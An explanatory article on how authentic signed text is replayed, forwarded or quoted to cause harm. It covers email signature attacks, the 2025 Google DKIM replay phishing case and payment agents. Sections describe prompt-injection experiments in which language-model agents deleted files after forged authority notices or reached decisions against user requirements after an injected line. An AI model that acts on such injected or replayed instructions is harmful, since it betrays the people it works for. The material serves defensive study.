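# Replay, quotation and forwarding of authentic signed text

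## What a signature proves about a text, and what it leaves open

A person or program computes a digital signature from a text with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Mail servers, banks and software publishers use signatures to detect forged or altered text. A signature does not tie a text to one reader or one occasion. Someone who holds a genuine signed text can replay it, presenting it unchanged to another recipient, for another task or at another time. They can also forward it to a new reader, either automatically with its old signature or by hand inside a new message, or quote it in a text that they sign or send themselves. In each case the signature on the result is valid, and the text may still do harm that its signer never intended.

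Replay of authentic signed text is a decades-old problem. In April 2025 attackers re-sent a genuine Google security alert to strangers, and its signature under DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail, the standard mail domains use to sign the messages they send) remained valid. The problem has become more pressing because companies now use agents, which are language models that use tools to send mail, make payments or edit files. Some agents already act on signed text. In the Agent Payments Protocol, users and merchants sign records called mandates to authorise parts of an agent's purchase.

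### Signing and verifying

The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the procedure. The signer runs the text through a hash function, which condenses it to a short digest. She computes the signature from the digest and her private key, and sends it with the text. The verifier is the program that checks a signature and the conditions attached to it before anyone acts on the text. It recomputes the digest and tests it against the signature with the signer's public key. The test fails if even one character of the text has changed.

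A valid signature means, with two qualifications, that the holder of this key once signed exactly these bytes. First, the holder may be a thief, since a stolen key produces valid signatures. Second, a signature may not be tied to a single key. *Seems Legit* (Jackson, Cremers and colleagues, 2019) explains that the standard definition of a secure signature scheme allows one signature to verify under several public keys, and that many modern schemes have this property. A verifier that accepts only a short list of known keys is less exposed to this problem, unless an attacker can get his own key onto the list.

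"Once" is vague on purpose. A signer can write any date she likes into her text, and Barker (2009), in *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness*, points out that a stated signing time gives no assurance unless the verifier can trust its source. (NIST (2025) proposed to withdraw this guidance because newer ANSI and ISO standards treat time-stamping more fully; the point itself still holds.)

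A signature does not establish whom the text was addressed to or on what occasion. Nor does it establish whether the signer composed every phrase, or whether she still wants what she wanted when she signed. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a proposal for joining up the security controls around agents, gives a longer list of open questions for cases where a program signs an agent's action, including whether that program had authority for this stage of the work and whether the permit is still current and unused. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), on robots controlled by language models, similarly cautions that a signature shows the key holder approved a mission, but the mission may still be unsafe, badly written or far too broad.

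### The trusted-author rule

An agent reads its owner's instructions, incoming mail, web pages and tool results as one sequence of tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes. Any of this material may contain a prompt injection, which is text that makes the agent act against the wishes of the person it works for. A line that claims authority does not help the agent tell its owner from an attacker because, as Leong (2026) observes in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, the claim is itself only more tokens, which the attacker chooses.

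Leong tested this with a forged notice in an agent's memory that claimed high authority and asked for the deletion of all files. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro made the deletion call in every trial, compared with 0%, 36% and 62% of baseline trials. The claim of authority was only part of the cause, because all ten models in a related test also deleted files after a casual request that gave a reason but claimed no authority. These are worst-case figures from one attack wording and a permissive set-up. Across a more varied set of 50 prompts, run on 29 hosted models, the mean rate was 1.21% under the scoring rule Leong fixed beforehand and 12.9% under a broader rule he chose after seeing the data.

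One proposal is therefore to check a text's origin outside the model. Under a trusted-author rule, an agent may follow instructions whose signature or sender is on an approved list. *A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework for agents, justifies such checks on the grounds that agents take in outside text without verifying its integrity or authenticity. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) extends the concern to prompts that an agent writes for itself as it works, because a poisoned document can lead it to write harmful ones, and proposes signing every prompt.

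Such checks do stop forgeries. Leong's monitor, which sits outside the model, rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed and unsigned records that he gave it. He calls this a test of correctness, since the checks are deterministic, and makes no claim about determined attackers. In 42 other trials, a party with a valid token of limited scope tried to bring about deletions within that scope, and succeeded in 31. The credentials were valid each time, but the monitor did not check whether anyone with the right to decide had wanted those files deleted.

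### One email, misused in three ways

Suppose a company's finance director emails its payments agent, "Please pay the attached invoice today and skip the second approval this once." The company normally requires two people to approve a payment, but she has a good reason to waive the rule. She signs the email and copies in the supplier. The verifier finds her key on the approved list, and the agent pays.

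A month later, someone at the supplier replays the email by sending the same agent an exact copy. The signature is still valid, "today" now appears to mean a different day, and the agent pays the invoice again, still without a second approval. If the original signature covered the body of the email but not the attachment, the sender can also substitute a new invoice.

Forwarding a signed email can cause errors even when there is no attacker. A rule in the director's mailbox might copy every message about invoices to the agent of a subsidiary, which also has the director on its list of trusted signers. The original signature is copied with the message, and the subsidiary pays a bill it does not owe. A colleague might also forward the email by hand to another agent, adding "see below, for your files" and signing the new message. The verifier then checks the colleague's key. His signature covers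 both the director's sentence and his own words, and it does not mark where one ends and the other begins.

As an example of quotation, suppose a fraudster has sent staff the same sentence under the director's name. The director sends a signed warning telling people and agents to ignore such messages, and quotes the sentence so that they can recognise it. An agent that reads only part of the warning, or reads it carelessly, now sees a request to pay without a second approval, under the authentic signature of an approved author.

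### Two faults

Two different things go wrong in these stories. In the replay and the automatic forwarding, the director wrote the words and meant them, but they reached a place or time she did not write them for. In the director's warning and the colleague's message, the signer vouched for a text that contained someone else's sentence. A single message can have both faults, for example when someone replays the warning to an agent that never saw the fraud.

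A signature protects a text well against changes in transit, but not against anything that entered the text before signing. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Signed but Not Safe*, using a chain of agents. One agent extracts each requirement from a user's request as a verbatim quotation with a condition that code can test. Code then signs the list, other agents work out a decision, and code checks that decision against the list. When the researchers altered the list in transit, no run with a signed list ended in a violation, compared with 79.2% of runs with an unsigned list.

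They then inserted one adversarial line before the signing step. The share of runs that ended in a decision against the user's requirements rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% with gpt-oss-20b, and from 16.7% to 97.2% with gemma-4-12b. In every attacked run that ended this way, the list was already corrupt when the code signed it. The models are small, the tasks are synthetic and the attack lines follow fixed templates, so the percentages are a poor guide to commercial systems. The finding about where the failure occurs is more likely to hold up, because it follows from the order of the steps. A signature protects a list from later changes, whether or not the list was correct when it was signed.

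The finance director faces the same risk if an assistant program drafts her emails. The program may have copied the words "and skip the second approval this once" from the supplier's last message, and she may have signed the draft without much attention.

### Binding the conditions of use

A signer can do a good deal about genuine words in the wrong place. She includes the conditions of use in the data that she signs, so that anyone who changes a condition breaks the signature. This is called binding. Instead of Sign(text) she computes

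**Sign(text, audience, purpose, nonce, expiry)**

The audience is the recipient or system the signer intends the text for. The purpose is the kind of act the text may authorise, for example a payment and nothing else. The nonce is a value the signer uses only once, so that a verifier can reject a second use of the same text. The expiry is the time after which verifiers no longer accept the text.

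The reasoning behind the formula owes much to *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols* (Abadi and Needham, 1996), a set of informal design rules first presented in 1994. The main principle is that "every message should say what it means", so that its interpretation depends only on its content. Another is that designers should clearly state the conditions for acting on a message, so that a reviewer can judge whether they are acceptable. The finance director's email falls short of the first principle, although any colleague would understand it. "Attached", "today" and "this once" depend for their meaning on circumstances that a signature over the sentence does not cover, and the sentence does not name its addressee.

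Abadi and Needham show what an omitted name can cost with a protocol by Denning and Sacco. Alice wants a private conversation with Bob. She chooses a fresh key K, signs it together with a timestamp T, and encrypts the result so that only Bob can open it:

Alice → Bob: Encrypt_Bob( Sign_Alice( K, T ) )

Bob decrypts the outer layer and re-encrypts the signed part for Carol. Carol finds Alice's valid signature on a recent key, concludes that she is talking to Alice, and may send Bob secrets that only Alice should see. The encryption for Bob was supposed to show that Alice meant the message for him, but Bob can replace that layer. Putting the names of the parties inside the signed part, next to K and T, prevents this. The audience field serves the same purpose in a signed text.

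*Protocol Interactions and the Chosen Protocol Attack* (Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner, 1998) describes the attack that underlies the case for including a signature's purpose in the signed data. An attacker writes a new protocol that uses the same keys as the protocol he wants to break. The new protocol may be very strong on its own, and the harm comes from the interaction between the two. In the chapter *Protocols* of his textbook *Security Engineering*, Ross Anderson gives the example of a pornographic website that asks a visitor to prove his age by signing a random-looking challenge with his phone. The criminals who run the site order gold coins from a dealer in the visitor's name and show him the dealer's transaction data as the challenge. He signs it, and they relay the signature to the dealer and collect the gold. The visitor did sign exactly those bytes, but if the signed data had included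 the words "proof of age" and the dealer's verifier had insisted on "payment", the signature would have been useless to the criminals.

Separate keys for separate uses would also help. NIST advises federal agencies to use signature key pairs only for signing, not for other purposes such as encryption. That rule still lets a person sign approvals, warnings and jokes with the same mail key.

A nonce and an expiry time are used to show that a message is fresh. Anderson mentions a prepayment electricity meter that stored only the last ticket entered, so a customer with two genuine tickets could recharge it without limit by alternating them. The table lists what the verifier must do for each field.

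| Field | Attack it stops | Check the verifier must make | Records the verifier must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Replay or forwarding to a recipient the signer did not choose | The signed audience is the verifier's own name | Its own unique name; nothing for each message |
| Purpose | Use of the text for another kind of act, including the chosen-protocol attack | The requested act is one that the signed purpose permits | A fixed list of purposes and the acts each permits |
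| Nonce | A second use of the same text with the same audience | The nonce is not among those already used | Every accepted nonce, at least until its text expires |
| Expiry | Use after the signer's deadline | The present time is before the expiry | Nothing for each message, but a reliable clock |

A signed text needs a nonce so that the verifier can reject replays before the deadline, and an expiry so that the verifier doesn't have to keep every nonce forever. If a company runs several copies of one agent under one name, the copies must share their list of nonces, or an attacker can present the text once to each copy. Expiry also depends on clocks, and Abadi and Needham warn that the machines' clocks must differ by much less than the lifetime of a message, and that everyone has to trust whatever keeps the time.

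A nonce chosen by the signer lets a verifier detect a second use, but does not show when she signed. If the verifier supplies a fresh value and the signer includes it, the signature gives some assurance of its timing, as Barker sets out, because she could not have signed that value before she received it. This requires a round trip between the two, which ordinary email does not provide.

### The four fields and the finance director

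The director's sentence contains most of these conditions in loose form. "Today" is an expiry, "this once" is a nonce, "pay" is a purpose, and the addressee is the audience. She could sign the sentence together with the unique name of the parent company's payments agent, the purpose "payment", a random number, and midnight as the expiry. If the supplier sends the email again next month, the expiry stops it. If he sends it again the same afternoon, only the nonce stops it. The subsidiary's verifier rejects its copy because the audience is wrong, provided that the two agents are not both named "payments agent". The colleague's covering note and the director's warning would carry some other purpose, such as "information", so a verifier that requires "payment" would not let either trigger a payment.

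The invoice has no field of its own, so the signed text has to include either its digest or its number, amount and account. Otherwise, "the attached invoice" could refer to any invoice attached to the email. The waiver is harder to handle because a purpose of "payment" covers paying a bill but not switching off a control. The company can add a purpose for waivers and decide who may sign for it, or it can decide that no email may waive the second approval, whoever signs. Abadi and Needham describe an access control list, which records who may do what, as a statement of trust in a person for a particular operation. A trusted-author rule that lists names but no operations is much broader and would allow the director to waive anything.

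Even when the fields are correct, the agent still has to interpret the sentence. If the email carries two invoices, code cannot tell from the nonce whether "this once" covers one payment or both, because the nonce only ensures that the email counts once. The fields also don't show who composed the words. Suppose the drafting program did copy "skip the second approval this once" from the supplier's message, and the director signed it today, to the right agent, as a payment with a waiver. All four checks would succeed, even though the supplier wrote the waiver for his own payment.

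## How signed S/MIME and OpenPGP letters are passed on and quoted

Encrypted email has the same weakness as the Denning–Sacco protocol, in which Bob re-encrypted Alice's signed key for Carol. The two main standards are S/MIME, which businesses and universities use, and OpenPGP, which descends from Phil Zimmermann's program PGP. Both let a sender sign a letter with her private key and then encrypt the signed letter with the recipient's public key, so that only he can read it.

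### A letter for Bob reaches Charlie

Davis (2001), in *Defective Sign & Encrypt in S/MIME, PKCS#7, MOSS, PEM, PGP, and XML*, named the attack "surreptitious forwarding". In one of his examples Alice cancels a deal with Bob, and Bob takes his revenge when she finds a new business partner, Charlie:

Alice → Bob: Encrypt_Bob( Sign_Alice( "The deal is off" ) )

Bob → Charlie: Encrypt_Charlie( Sign_Alice( "The deal is off" ) )

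Bob decrypts the letter with his own private key, as Alice intended, and now has her sentence with her signature on it. He encrypts both with Charlie's public key and sends them to Charlie with Alice's address in the From line, which her signature does not cover. Charlie decrypts the letter, finds that the signature is valid and concludes that Alice has broken off her deal with him. Bob can do this without having Alice's private key or breaking any encryption.

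Davis's other example messages show how the harm varies. If Bob forwards "I love you" to Charlie, he embarrasses Alice, Charlie or both. If he forwards "I.O.U. $10K", Charlie receives Alice's signed promise to pay Bob. She may not mind Charlie seeing it, but she never meant to owe him money. If Bob forwards "sales plan", he passes his company's secrets to a competitor, and the signature makes it look as though Alice sent them.

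### What the recipient can and cannot tell

When Alice signs a letter and then encrypts it to Bob, she gets what she wants, because Bob can tell who wrote it and nobody else can read it on the way to him. But Bob can't tell who encrypted it, because his encryption key is public and anyone can use it. He therefore can't tell how many people read the letter before he did, or whether Alice meant it for him.

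Davis argues that people expect more because they think of encryption as a secret code that two people share. If only Alice and Bob have the code, a message Bob receives in that code must be from Alice and meant for him. With public keys, when a letter opens with his key, the recipient tends to take that as proof that the author addressed it to him.

Encrypting first and signing afterwards is no better. Charlie can intercept Alice's letter to Bob and replace her outer signature with his own. If the letter contains "my idea", Bob will credit Charlie with an idea that Charlie has never read. Davis also describes an attack by Anderson and Needham on letters that the sender encrypts with RSA and then signs. Under certain conditions on the size of his key's factors, Bob can construct a new public key for himself that makes Alice's signed ciphertext look like the encryption of a message he chose.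 Abadi and Needham recommend signing first because someone who signs ciphertext may not know what it contains. Signing first is the right order, but the signature still doesn't name the recipient.

### Davis's repairs

All five of Davis's repairs make the inner layer of the letter depend on the outer one, so replacing the outer layer creates a mismatch between the two.

| Repair | What Alice sends to Bob | How a swap of the outer layer shows |
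|---|---|---|
| Sign the recipient's name | Encrypt_Bob( Sign_Alice( "To Bob", text ) ) | Charlie finds Bob's name under Alice's signature |
| Encrypt the sender's name | Sign_Alice( Encrypt_Bob( "Alice", text ), digest of text ) | Bob finds Alice's name inside a letter that Charlie has signed |
| Include both names | Either of these orders, with "Alice to Bob" in the text | The names do not match the keys |
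| Sign again | Sign_Alice( Encrypt_Bob( Sign_Alice( text ) ), digest of Bob's key ) | Charlie finds no outer signature by Alice that covers his key |
| Encrypt again | Encrypt_Bob( Sign_Alice( Encrypt_Bob( text ), digest of text ) ) | Charlie cannot decrypt the inner layer |

Davis calls the first repair the simplest. It takes almost no computing time, but the standards would have to specify where the name goes so that software can find it. Signing twice is slow, but it fits the existing S/MIME format, and its only new rule is that the recipient must compare the innermost key with the outermost one. Whichever repair the sender uses, the recipient's software must require it and warn him when it is missing. Otherwise Bob can forward one of Alice's letters that has no name in it.

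The recipient's name in the signed text does the same job as the audience field of the previous section. It deals with the cancelled deal, the love letter and the I.O.U., because Charlie can see that Alice was writing to Bob. It helps less with the sales plan, because Bob can still show the plan to a competitor, although the signed name now points to him as the source of the leak. The name also doesn't show which occasion the letter was written for. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on a second deal a year later, and someone who runs a mail server has kept a copy of the old encrypted letter. That person can send it to Bob again without being able to read it, and Bob will see his own name and Alice's valid signature on "The deal is off".

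### Why the standards left it to users

Members of the working groups for the early standard PEM (Privacy-Enhanced Mail), S/MIME and the XML security standards told Davis that their groups had discussed surreptitious forwarding and decided not to address it, partly because a sender who wanted protection could already put the recipient's name, or the whole mail header, into the text before signing. The PEM group also expected the context to reveal the forwarding in most cases, because a letter that begins "Dear Bob" would look odd to Charlie. It regarded forwarding as a type of replay, which it thought no email mechanism could prevent.

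A misunderstanding may also have contributed. The 1988 X.509 standard included a message format that encrypted before signing, and researchers soon found that an attacker could replace the signature. I'Anson and Mitchell published a repaired version in 1990. It worked because the sender signed the recipient's name together with the message, but they attributed the improvement to signing before encrypting. Later mail standards signed first but left out the name. Davis thinks the standards would have included the name if the paper had explained its purpose.

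He accepts that the committees worked in good faith but thinks their view of the user was out of date by 2001. They had written for system administrators who could judge such risks, but ordinary companies were now buying the software. Programmers could safely use SSL, the protocol that then protected web connections, without repairing it first, and he saw no reason why mail should be different. The S/MIME specification of the time mentioned "security ramifications" in the choice between signing first and encrypting first, but did not mention that a recipient could re-encrypt a signed letter.

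Kaufman (2001), in *crypto flaw in secure mail standards*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, objected to Davis's claim that every secure email protocol had the flaw. Lotus Notes, an office mail system older than most of the standards, already signed the To, From, CC and Subject fields and the time of sending. Kaufman preferred to call the problem a flaw in cryptographic engineering, and agreed that the designers of the standards had known about it. In another reply, a poster signing as derek also blamed the way email used the cryptography, and suggested signing the To and Cc fields as the simple fix. Both disagreed with Davis more about where to place the blame than about the remedy, since the fix they describe is a form of Davis's first repair.

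The PEM group's argument from context was reasonable for personal letters between people who know each other. It is weaker for short business messages, and weaker still for an agent that receives "The deal is off" with a valid signature and has no memory of what Alice and Charlie discussed last week. Even for human readers, the argument depends on their being able to see the whole text.

### Replies that give away an old letter

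Müller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2019), in *Re: What's Up Johnny?*, attacked that assumption using quoted replies, starting from a trick specialists already knew. Eve, who runs a mail server, copies an encrypted letter from Alice to Bob. She can't read it, so she sends it to Bob from her own address. Bob's mail client decrypts it, and if he replies and quotes the message, Eve receives Alice's letter in readable form. Specialists generally accepted this risk because Bob would see "Hi Bob" at the top and "Yours, Alice" at the bottom of a letter that supposedly came from Eve. Alice's signature does not prevent the trick, since Eve can strip it and sign the message herself.

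The researchers found a way to hide the old letter. An email can have several parts, such as text, a picture and an attachment, and neither S/MIME nor OpenPGP covered emails in which only some parts are encrypted. Eve writes a harmless question as the first part and adds the captured ciphertext as a later part. Many clients decrypt the later part and join everything into one document. Eve uses formatting to make the decrypted part invisible, or many blank lines to push it off the screen. Bob sees a question about his work and answers it, and his client quotes the whole document, including the part he never saw. Encrypting the reply doesn't help, because his client encrypts it for Eve.

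A single reply can leak hundreds of letters in this way. Eve must first obtain the encrypted letters, for example from a compromised server or mailbox, but she may have done so years earlier. Obtaining them is difficult, but end-to-end encryption exists to protect letters in this situation.

### Replies that sign someone else's words

The second attack does not require captured letters. In the researchers' example, Johnny is a commander-in-chief who signs all his mail. Eve writes to him, "I hereby declare war." He answers, "Sorry Eve, You can't do that", and his client quotes her sentence below his own and signs the whole message. Anyone who reads the reply can see that Eve wrote the quoted sentence, because a line above it attributes it to her and a ">" marks it as a quotation.

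Eve therefore puts two texts in her next email, together with formatting rules that choose which one appears based on screen width. A phone shows "What's up Johnny?", and a desktop computer shows the declaration of war. Johnny reads the message on his phone and replies that he is fine. His reply quotes both texts and the formatting rules, and his signature covers everything. Eve forwards the reply to the armed forces, where an officer opens it on a desktop computer and sees a declaration of war with a valid signature by the commander-in-chief. Some clients also obey rules that depend on the mail program or even the mailbox address. An investigator who looked at the source of the message would find the trick, though perhaps too late to prevent harm.

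The officer's screen shows him only part of what Johnny signed. If a program strips out the formatting before passing the mail to an agent, the agent could receive the visible and hidden text one after the other, under the same signature.

### How many clients failed

Müller and colleagues tested 24 mail clients in their default settings, with extra encryption software where a client needed it. Of the 19 that could handle OpenPGP, 17 were vulnerable to at least one of the attacks, as were 21 of the 22 that could handle S/MIME. These totals combine several weaknesses of different severity:

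- Seven clients, including Apple Mail and Thunderbird, decrypted an old letter, hid it completely and included it in the reply. Another six also leaked the letter but could not hide it completely, so Eve had to rely on blank lines or a long conversation history.
- Ten clients, including Thunderbird, the iOS Mail app and Outlook Web Application, kept the sender's formatting rules in a signed reply, which is what Eve needs to obtain Johnny's signature.
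- Of the 20 clients that displayed formatted mail by default, 18 would show the officer the wrong text once Eve had such a reply.

The researchers count a client as vulnerable to the signing attack if it fails on either Johnny's side or the officer's side. Eve needs both failures, but they can be in different programs. Only ten of the 24 clients would have made Johnny sign the hidden text, far fewer than the headline totals suggest. The tested versions are now old (they include iOS 11 and Thunderbird 52), so the counts are a poor guide to the same products today.

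Some clients resisted the decryption attack more or less by accident. Their developers told the researchers that they had never considered partly encrypted messages, so their software left the hidden part encrypted. Clients that supported more of the mail format were more likely to be vulnerable.

### The proposed fixes

To prevent the decryption attack, the researchers propose that a client decrypt a message only if the whole message is a single encrypted part. An older OpenPGP format encrypts each part separately, and for that format they propose that the client show the parts in separate windows or tabs and quote only the first one in a reply. Protecting Bob's client isn't enough, because Eve can try the same attack on Alice. Mail clients usually encrypt a letter for the sender as well, so that she can reread it.

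To counter the signing attack, the researchers recommend that clients convert quoted text to plain text when replying and never sign formatting that came from someone else's message. Eight of the 24 clients already replied in plain text. Ignoring all formatting in incoming mail would be safer still, but they consider that unrealistic because businesses expect formatted mail.

In plain text, Johnny can see everything he signs, but his signature still covers Eve's quoted sentence, just as the finance director's signature covered the fraudster's. Only the ">" and the attribution line above it mark the sentence as Eve's. Anyone can type those characters, and software or people can drop them when they copy the text.

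### Signing the header fields

The current answer to Davis's problem is RFC 9788, a proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's technical standards. *Header Protection for Cryptographically Protected Email* (Gillmor, Hoeneisen and Melnikov, 2025) describes how a mail client should sign the header as well as the body. When Alice sends a letter, her client copies every header field it knows at that point, including To, Cc, From, Date and Subject, into the part that she signs. The receiving client displays the signed values and ignores any different values outside the signed part, except for some From addresses that it can't verify.

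If Bob re-encrypts "The deal is off" for Charlie, the signed To field still contains Bob's address, and the signed Subject may reveal which deal Alice meant. This is Davis's first repair, with the recipient's name in a fixed place. The scheme also records whether Alice herself encrypted the letter. That helps when she sent a signed but unencrypted letter and somebody later encrypted it to make it look confidential. It doesn't help against Bob, because Alice did encrypt her letter to him and the record remains true after he re-encrypts it.

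The signed fields also protect replies. Mallory might obtain a copy of an encrypted letter from Alice to Bob and resend it to Bob with her own address added to the Cc line. If Bob chooses "Reply All", his client may encrypt the quoted letter for Mallory. RFC 9788 therefore requires clients to take the addresses for a reply only from the signed fields. This rule would not stop the hidden letters of Müller and colleagues, since Eve is the real author of the outer message and Bob means to answer her. The companion document *Guidance on End-to-End Email Security* (Gillmor, Melnikov and Hoeneisen, 2025) addresses that case by recommending that cryptographic protection apply to a message as a whole rather than to some of its parts.

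The signed To field is an imperfect check on whether Alice meant a letter for Charlie. His address is missing from it when Bob forwards him Alice's letter, but also when Alice sends him a blind copy. RFC 9788 notes that a client can infer from the missing address that its user was probably a Bcc recipient. A client that rejected every such letter would lose genuine mail, so a human reader has to judge.

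Gillmor and colleagues are stricter about programs that act on email. When such a program's action depends on header fields, it must use only signed ones. Their example is a mailing list whose administrators approve messages by email. For each waiting message, the system creates a new address for approving it and another for rejecting it. An administrator sends a signed email to one of them, and the system acts only if that address appears in the signed To field. Otherwise, it reports an error.

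This is a neat design because the address replaces several binding fields, identifying the recipient, the act and the particular message that the administrator is deciding on. The finance director's company could do the same with a fresh address for each invoice. The program can be strict because it doesn't have to understand what the administrator writes in the body. If an agent reads "approve this, but only the first half", the address doesn't help it interpret the second clause.

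Without such an arrangement, signed headers leave most conditions of use unspecified. There is no field for purpose, and the Subject line is free text. The Date header records when the sender claims to have written the letter, not when it expires. Each letter normally carries a Message-ID, which a receiving program could treat as a nonce.

### How far mail clients apply it

S/MIME has been able to sign headers since version 3.1, but the method never came into wide use. It wrapped the entire message inside another one. Some clients showed the result as an attachment, sometimes without any sign that the contents were signed, and others could not display it at all. Sending software therefore avoided the method, which left developers little reason to improve how clients received such messages. RFC 9788 tries to solve this with a format that older clients can display. In an older client, a message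 that is signed but not encrypted looks the same as before, while an encrypted one may show "[...]" in place of the subject.

RFC 9788, which the IETF published in August 2025, recommends but does not require that clients protect the header of every signed message. Most clients protected only the body at that time, and the companion guidance classes most clients with encryption or signing features as "legacy" because they did not yet follow its advice. The analysis behind RFC 9788 concentrates on S/MIME. According to the RFC, the method should also work for OpenPGP mail in the modern format, and clients are likely to go on handling letters with unsigned headers for a long time, possibly forever. Bob can therefore still forward any letter that Alice signed before she changed her software, and Charlie's client will find no signed To field to compare with his address.

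## Google's security alert re-sent to strangers in April 2025

Unlike S/MIME and OpenPGP signatures, which come from a person, a DKIM signature comes from a mail domain. One of the domain's servers signs each outgoing message, usually without the author knowing. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011), the standard also known as RFC 6376, describes DKIM as a way to claim "some responsibility" for a message and leaves strong proof of authorship to OpenPGP and S/MIME. Receiving servers still give the signature a lot of weight, because a verified domain name lets them build up a reputation for each sender. In April 2025 attackers exploited Google's reputation by getting Google to sign their text and then re-sending the signed message to people Google had never written to.

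### How a domain signs an email

The signing server works in three steps:

1. It hashes the body, including any attachments, and writes the result into a new header field, DKIM-Signature. The same field names the signing domain (d=), the key (s=, the "selector") and the header fields that the signature will cover (h=).
2. It hashes those header fields together with the DKIM-Signature field itself, in which the place for the signature is still empty. This second hash also protects the body, because the first hash is part of what goes into it.
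3. It signs the second hash with the domain's private key and fills in the empty place (b=).

The receiving server gets the matching public key from the DNS, the internet's directory of domain names, where the signing domain publishes it. Google's alert listed the domain accounts.google.com and the selector 20230601, so the server looks up 20230601._domainkey.accounts.google.com. It then recomputes both hashes and tests the signature. If everything matches, it reports a pass and the name of the signing domain. If not, Crocker and colleagues advise treating the message as if it had no signature, since harmless changes in transit can also break a signature.

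The signer must sign the From field and may choose which other fields to sign. Crocker and colleagues recommend To, Cc, Subject and Date, among others. The signature never covers the envelope, which consists of the sender and recipient addresses that mail servers exchange before the message itself. Servers deliver by the envelope and ignore the To line, which is why blind copies and automatic forwarding work. Anyone who has received a signed message can therefore send it to any address without breaking the signature.

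DKIM by itself does not require the signing domain to match the From address, so a fraudster could put a bank's address in the From line and sign with a domain of his own. A further standard closes this gap, the IETF's *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*. With DMARC, a domain owner publishes a record that tells receivers how to handle mail that uses the domain's name and fails the check. A message passes if it has either of two things:

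- a valid DKIM signature from a domain that "aligns" with the From domain
- a pass under SPF (Sender Policy Framework), which checks whether the delivering server may send for the domain in the envelope's return address, again for a domain that aligns with the From domain.

"Relaxed" alignment requires only that the two domains belong to the same organisation, as accounts.google.com and google.com do, while "strict" alignment requires them to be identical. Because a message needs to pass only one of the two checks, one whose DKIM signature remains valid can pass DMARC from any server.

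### What Nick Johnson received

On 16 April 2025 Nick Johnson, lead developer of the Ethereum Name Service, posted on X about an email that had reached his Gmail inbox. According to The Hacker News' *Phishers Exploit Google Sites and DKIM Replay* (2025), the message claimed that a law enforcement agency had issued a subpoena for the contents of his Google account. It invited him to follow a link to sites.google.com, where anyone with a Google account can publish a page, to examine the case or submit a protest. The link led to an imitation of Google's support site, whose buttons opened a copy of the Google sign-in page. Gmail showed no warning and filed the message in the same conversation as his genuine security alerts.

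Johnson worked out that the attackers had produced the alert using OAuth, the standard that lets users give outside applications access to their accounts.

1. They registered a domain and created a Google account with the address "me@" at that domain.
2. They created an OAuth application and entered the whole phishing message as the application's name.
3. They gave the application access to their own account. Google automatically emailed a security alert to the "me@" address, with the application's name in the text, and signed it.
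4. They forwarded the alert, unchanged, to their victims.

Two details made the email more convincing. Gmail shortens the user's own address to "me" in the recipient line, so a message to "me@" some other domain looked as if it was for the reader. According to Daily Security Review's *Attackers Abuse Google OAuth in Sophisticated DKIM Replay Phishing Scheme*, the attackers also put a lot of blank space after their text to separate it from the rest of Google's notification.

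*Google Spoofed Via DKIM Replay Attack*, an analysis by EasyDMARC, a company that sells email authentication services, traces one copy from an Outlook account through a relay called Jellyfish to the mail forwarding service of the domain registrar Namecheap, and from there to Gmail. The forwarding service changed the return address in the envelope, so SPF passed for a domain unrelated to Google. It also added its own DKIM signature, which did not align with the From address either. Google's original signature was still valid, and this was enough for the message to pass DMARC. EasyDMARC later reproduced the attack with a free Namecheap mailbox and a forwarding rule.

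Johnson gave the From address as no-reply@google.com, and Kaspersky gives it as no-reply@accounts.google.com. The message passes relaxed alignment with either address, but only Kaspersky's version would pass strict alignment. Strict alignment would not stop attackers from replaying alerts that already meet it, because they leave the From line unchanged.

A careful reader could have noticed a mismatch in Gmail's details for the message, which listed accounts.google.com next to "signed by" and an unrelated forwarding domain next to "mailed by". Filters that look beyond authentication may also catch such mail. Abnormal AI's *Replay, Reuse, and Rob* (2025) describes a case in which Microsoft flagged such a message after SPF, DKIM and DMARC had all passed at earlier stops.

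### Google's signature, the attackers' words

This email combined two faults that appeared separately in the finance director's messages. Google wrote the alert for the owner of the "me@" account, but the signature did not tie it to that person. Google also wrote only part of the text, because its template left a space for the application's name, and strangers filled that space with several sentences and a link.

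The attackers needed both a signature that stayed valid for other recipients and a template that included text they had written. If the signature had been valid only for the original recipient, they could have sent the phishing text only to themselves. If the template had contained only a short, harmless name, victims would have received a puzzling notice about an unfamiliar application, without the false subpoena or link.

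In a podcast, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet attacks, said instead that the attackers took the signature and signed headers from a genuine alert and attached them to an email whose body they had written. This would not have worked, because the new body would not match the body hash in the DKIM-Signature field, and replacing that hash would break the signature.

There are two exceptions, and neither would have allowed a new body here. A signer can choose a "relaxed" comparison that tolerates changes in spacing, and can also use the optional l= tag to sign only the first part of the body, so that mailing lists can add a footer. Crocker and colleagues warn that attackers can use this tag to hide the original text behind their own. EasyDMARC reports that the forwarder's signature had such a limit, covering the first 52,331 bytes, but that signature played no part in the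 DMARC pass. EasyDMARC also reproduced the attack without changing the body, since the attackers' words were already in the alert when Google signed it.

Crocker and colleagues foresaw that signed messages could contain false content. In their view, DKIM's job is to deliver a validated domain name, and the receiver must judge whether to trust that domain. This describes the standard fairly, but it is little help to a recipient who has good reason to trust Google.

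### Google's responses

Google first declined to fix the OAuth bug and then agreed to, according to TechNadu's *Google Spoofed Via DKIM Replay Attack and OAuth Infrastructure Flaw Exploit*. It then told The Hacker News that it knew of this type of targeted attack and had "rolled out protections to shut down this avenue for abuse", and advised users to turn on two-factor authentication and passkeys. It gave the same statement to the British consumer organisation Which?. IT Brew's *Google restricts app-name parameters in response to ‘sophisticated’ phishing attack* (2025) reported that by the end of the month the company had restricted what developers can enter as an application name.

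Johnson had also asked Google to disable scripts and embedded content on Google Sites, which had made the fake sign-in page easy to build. Google did not agree. Its spokesperson Ross Richendrfer told IT Brew that websites can do almost nothing without JavaScript, and that Google scans for and blocks abusive scripts.

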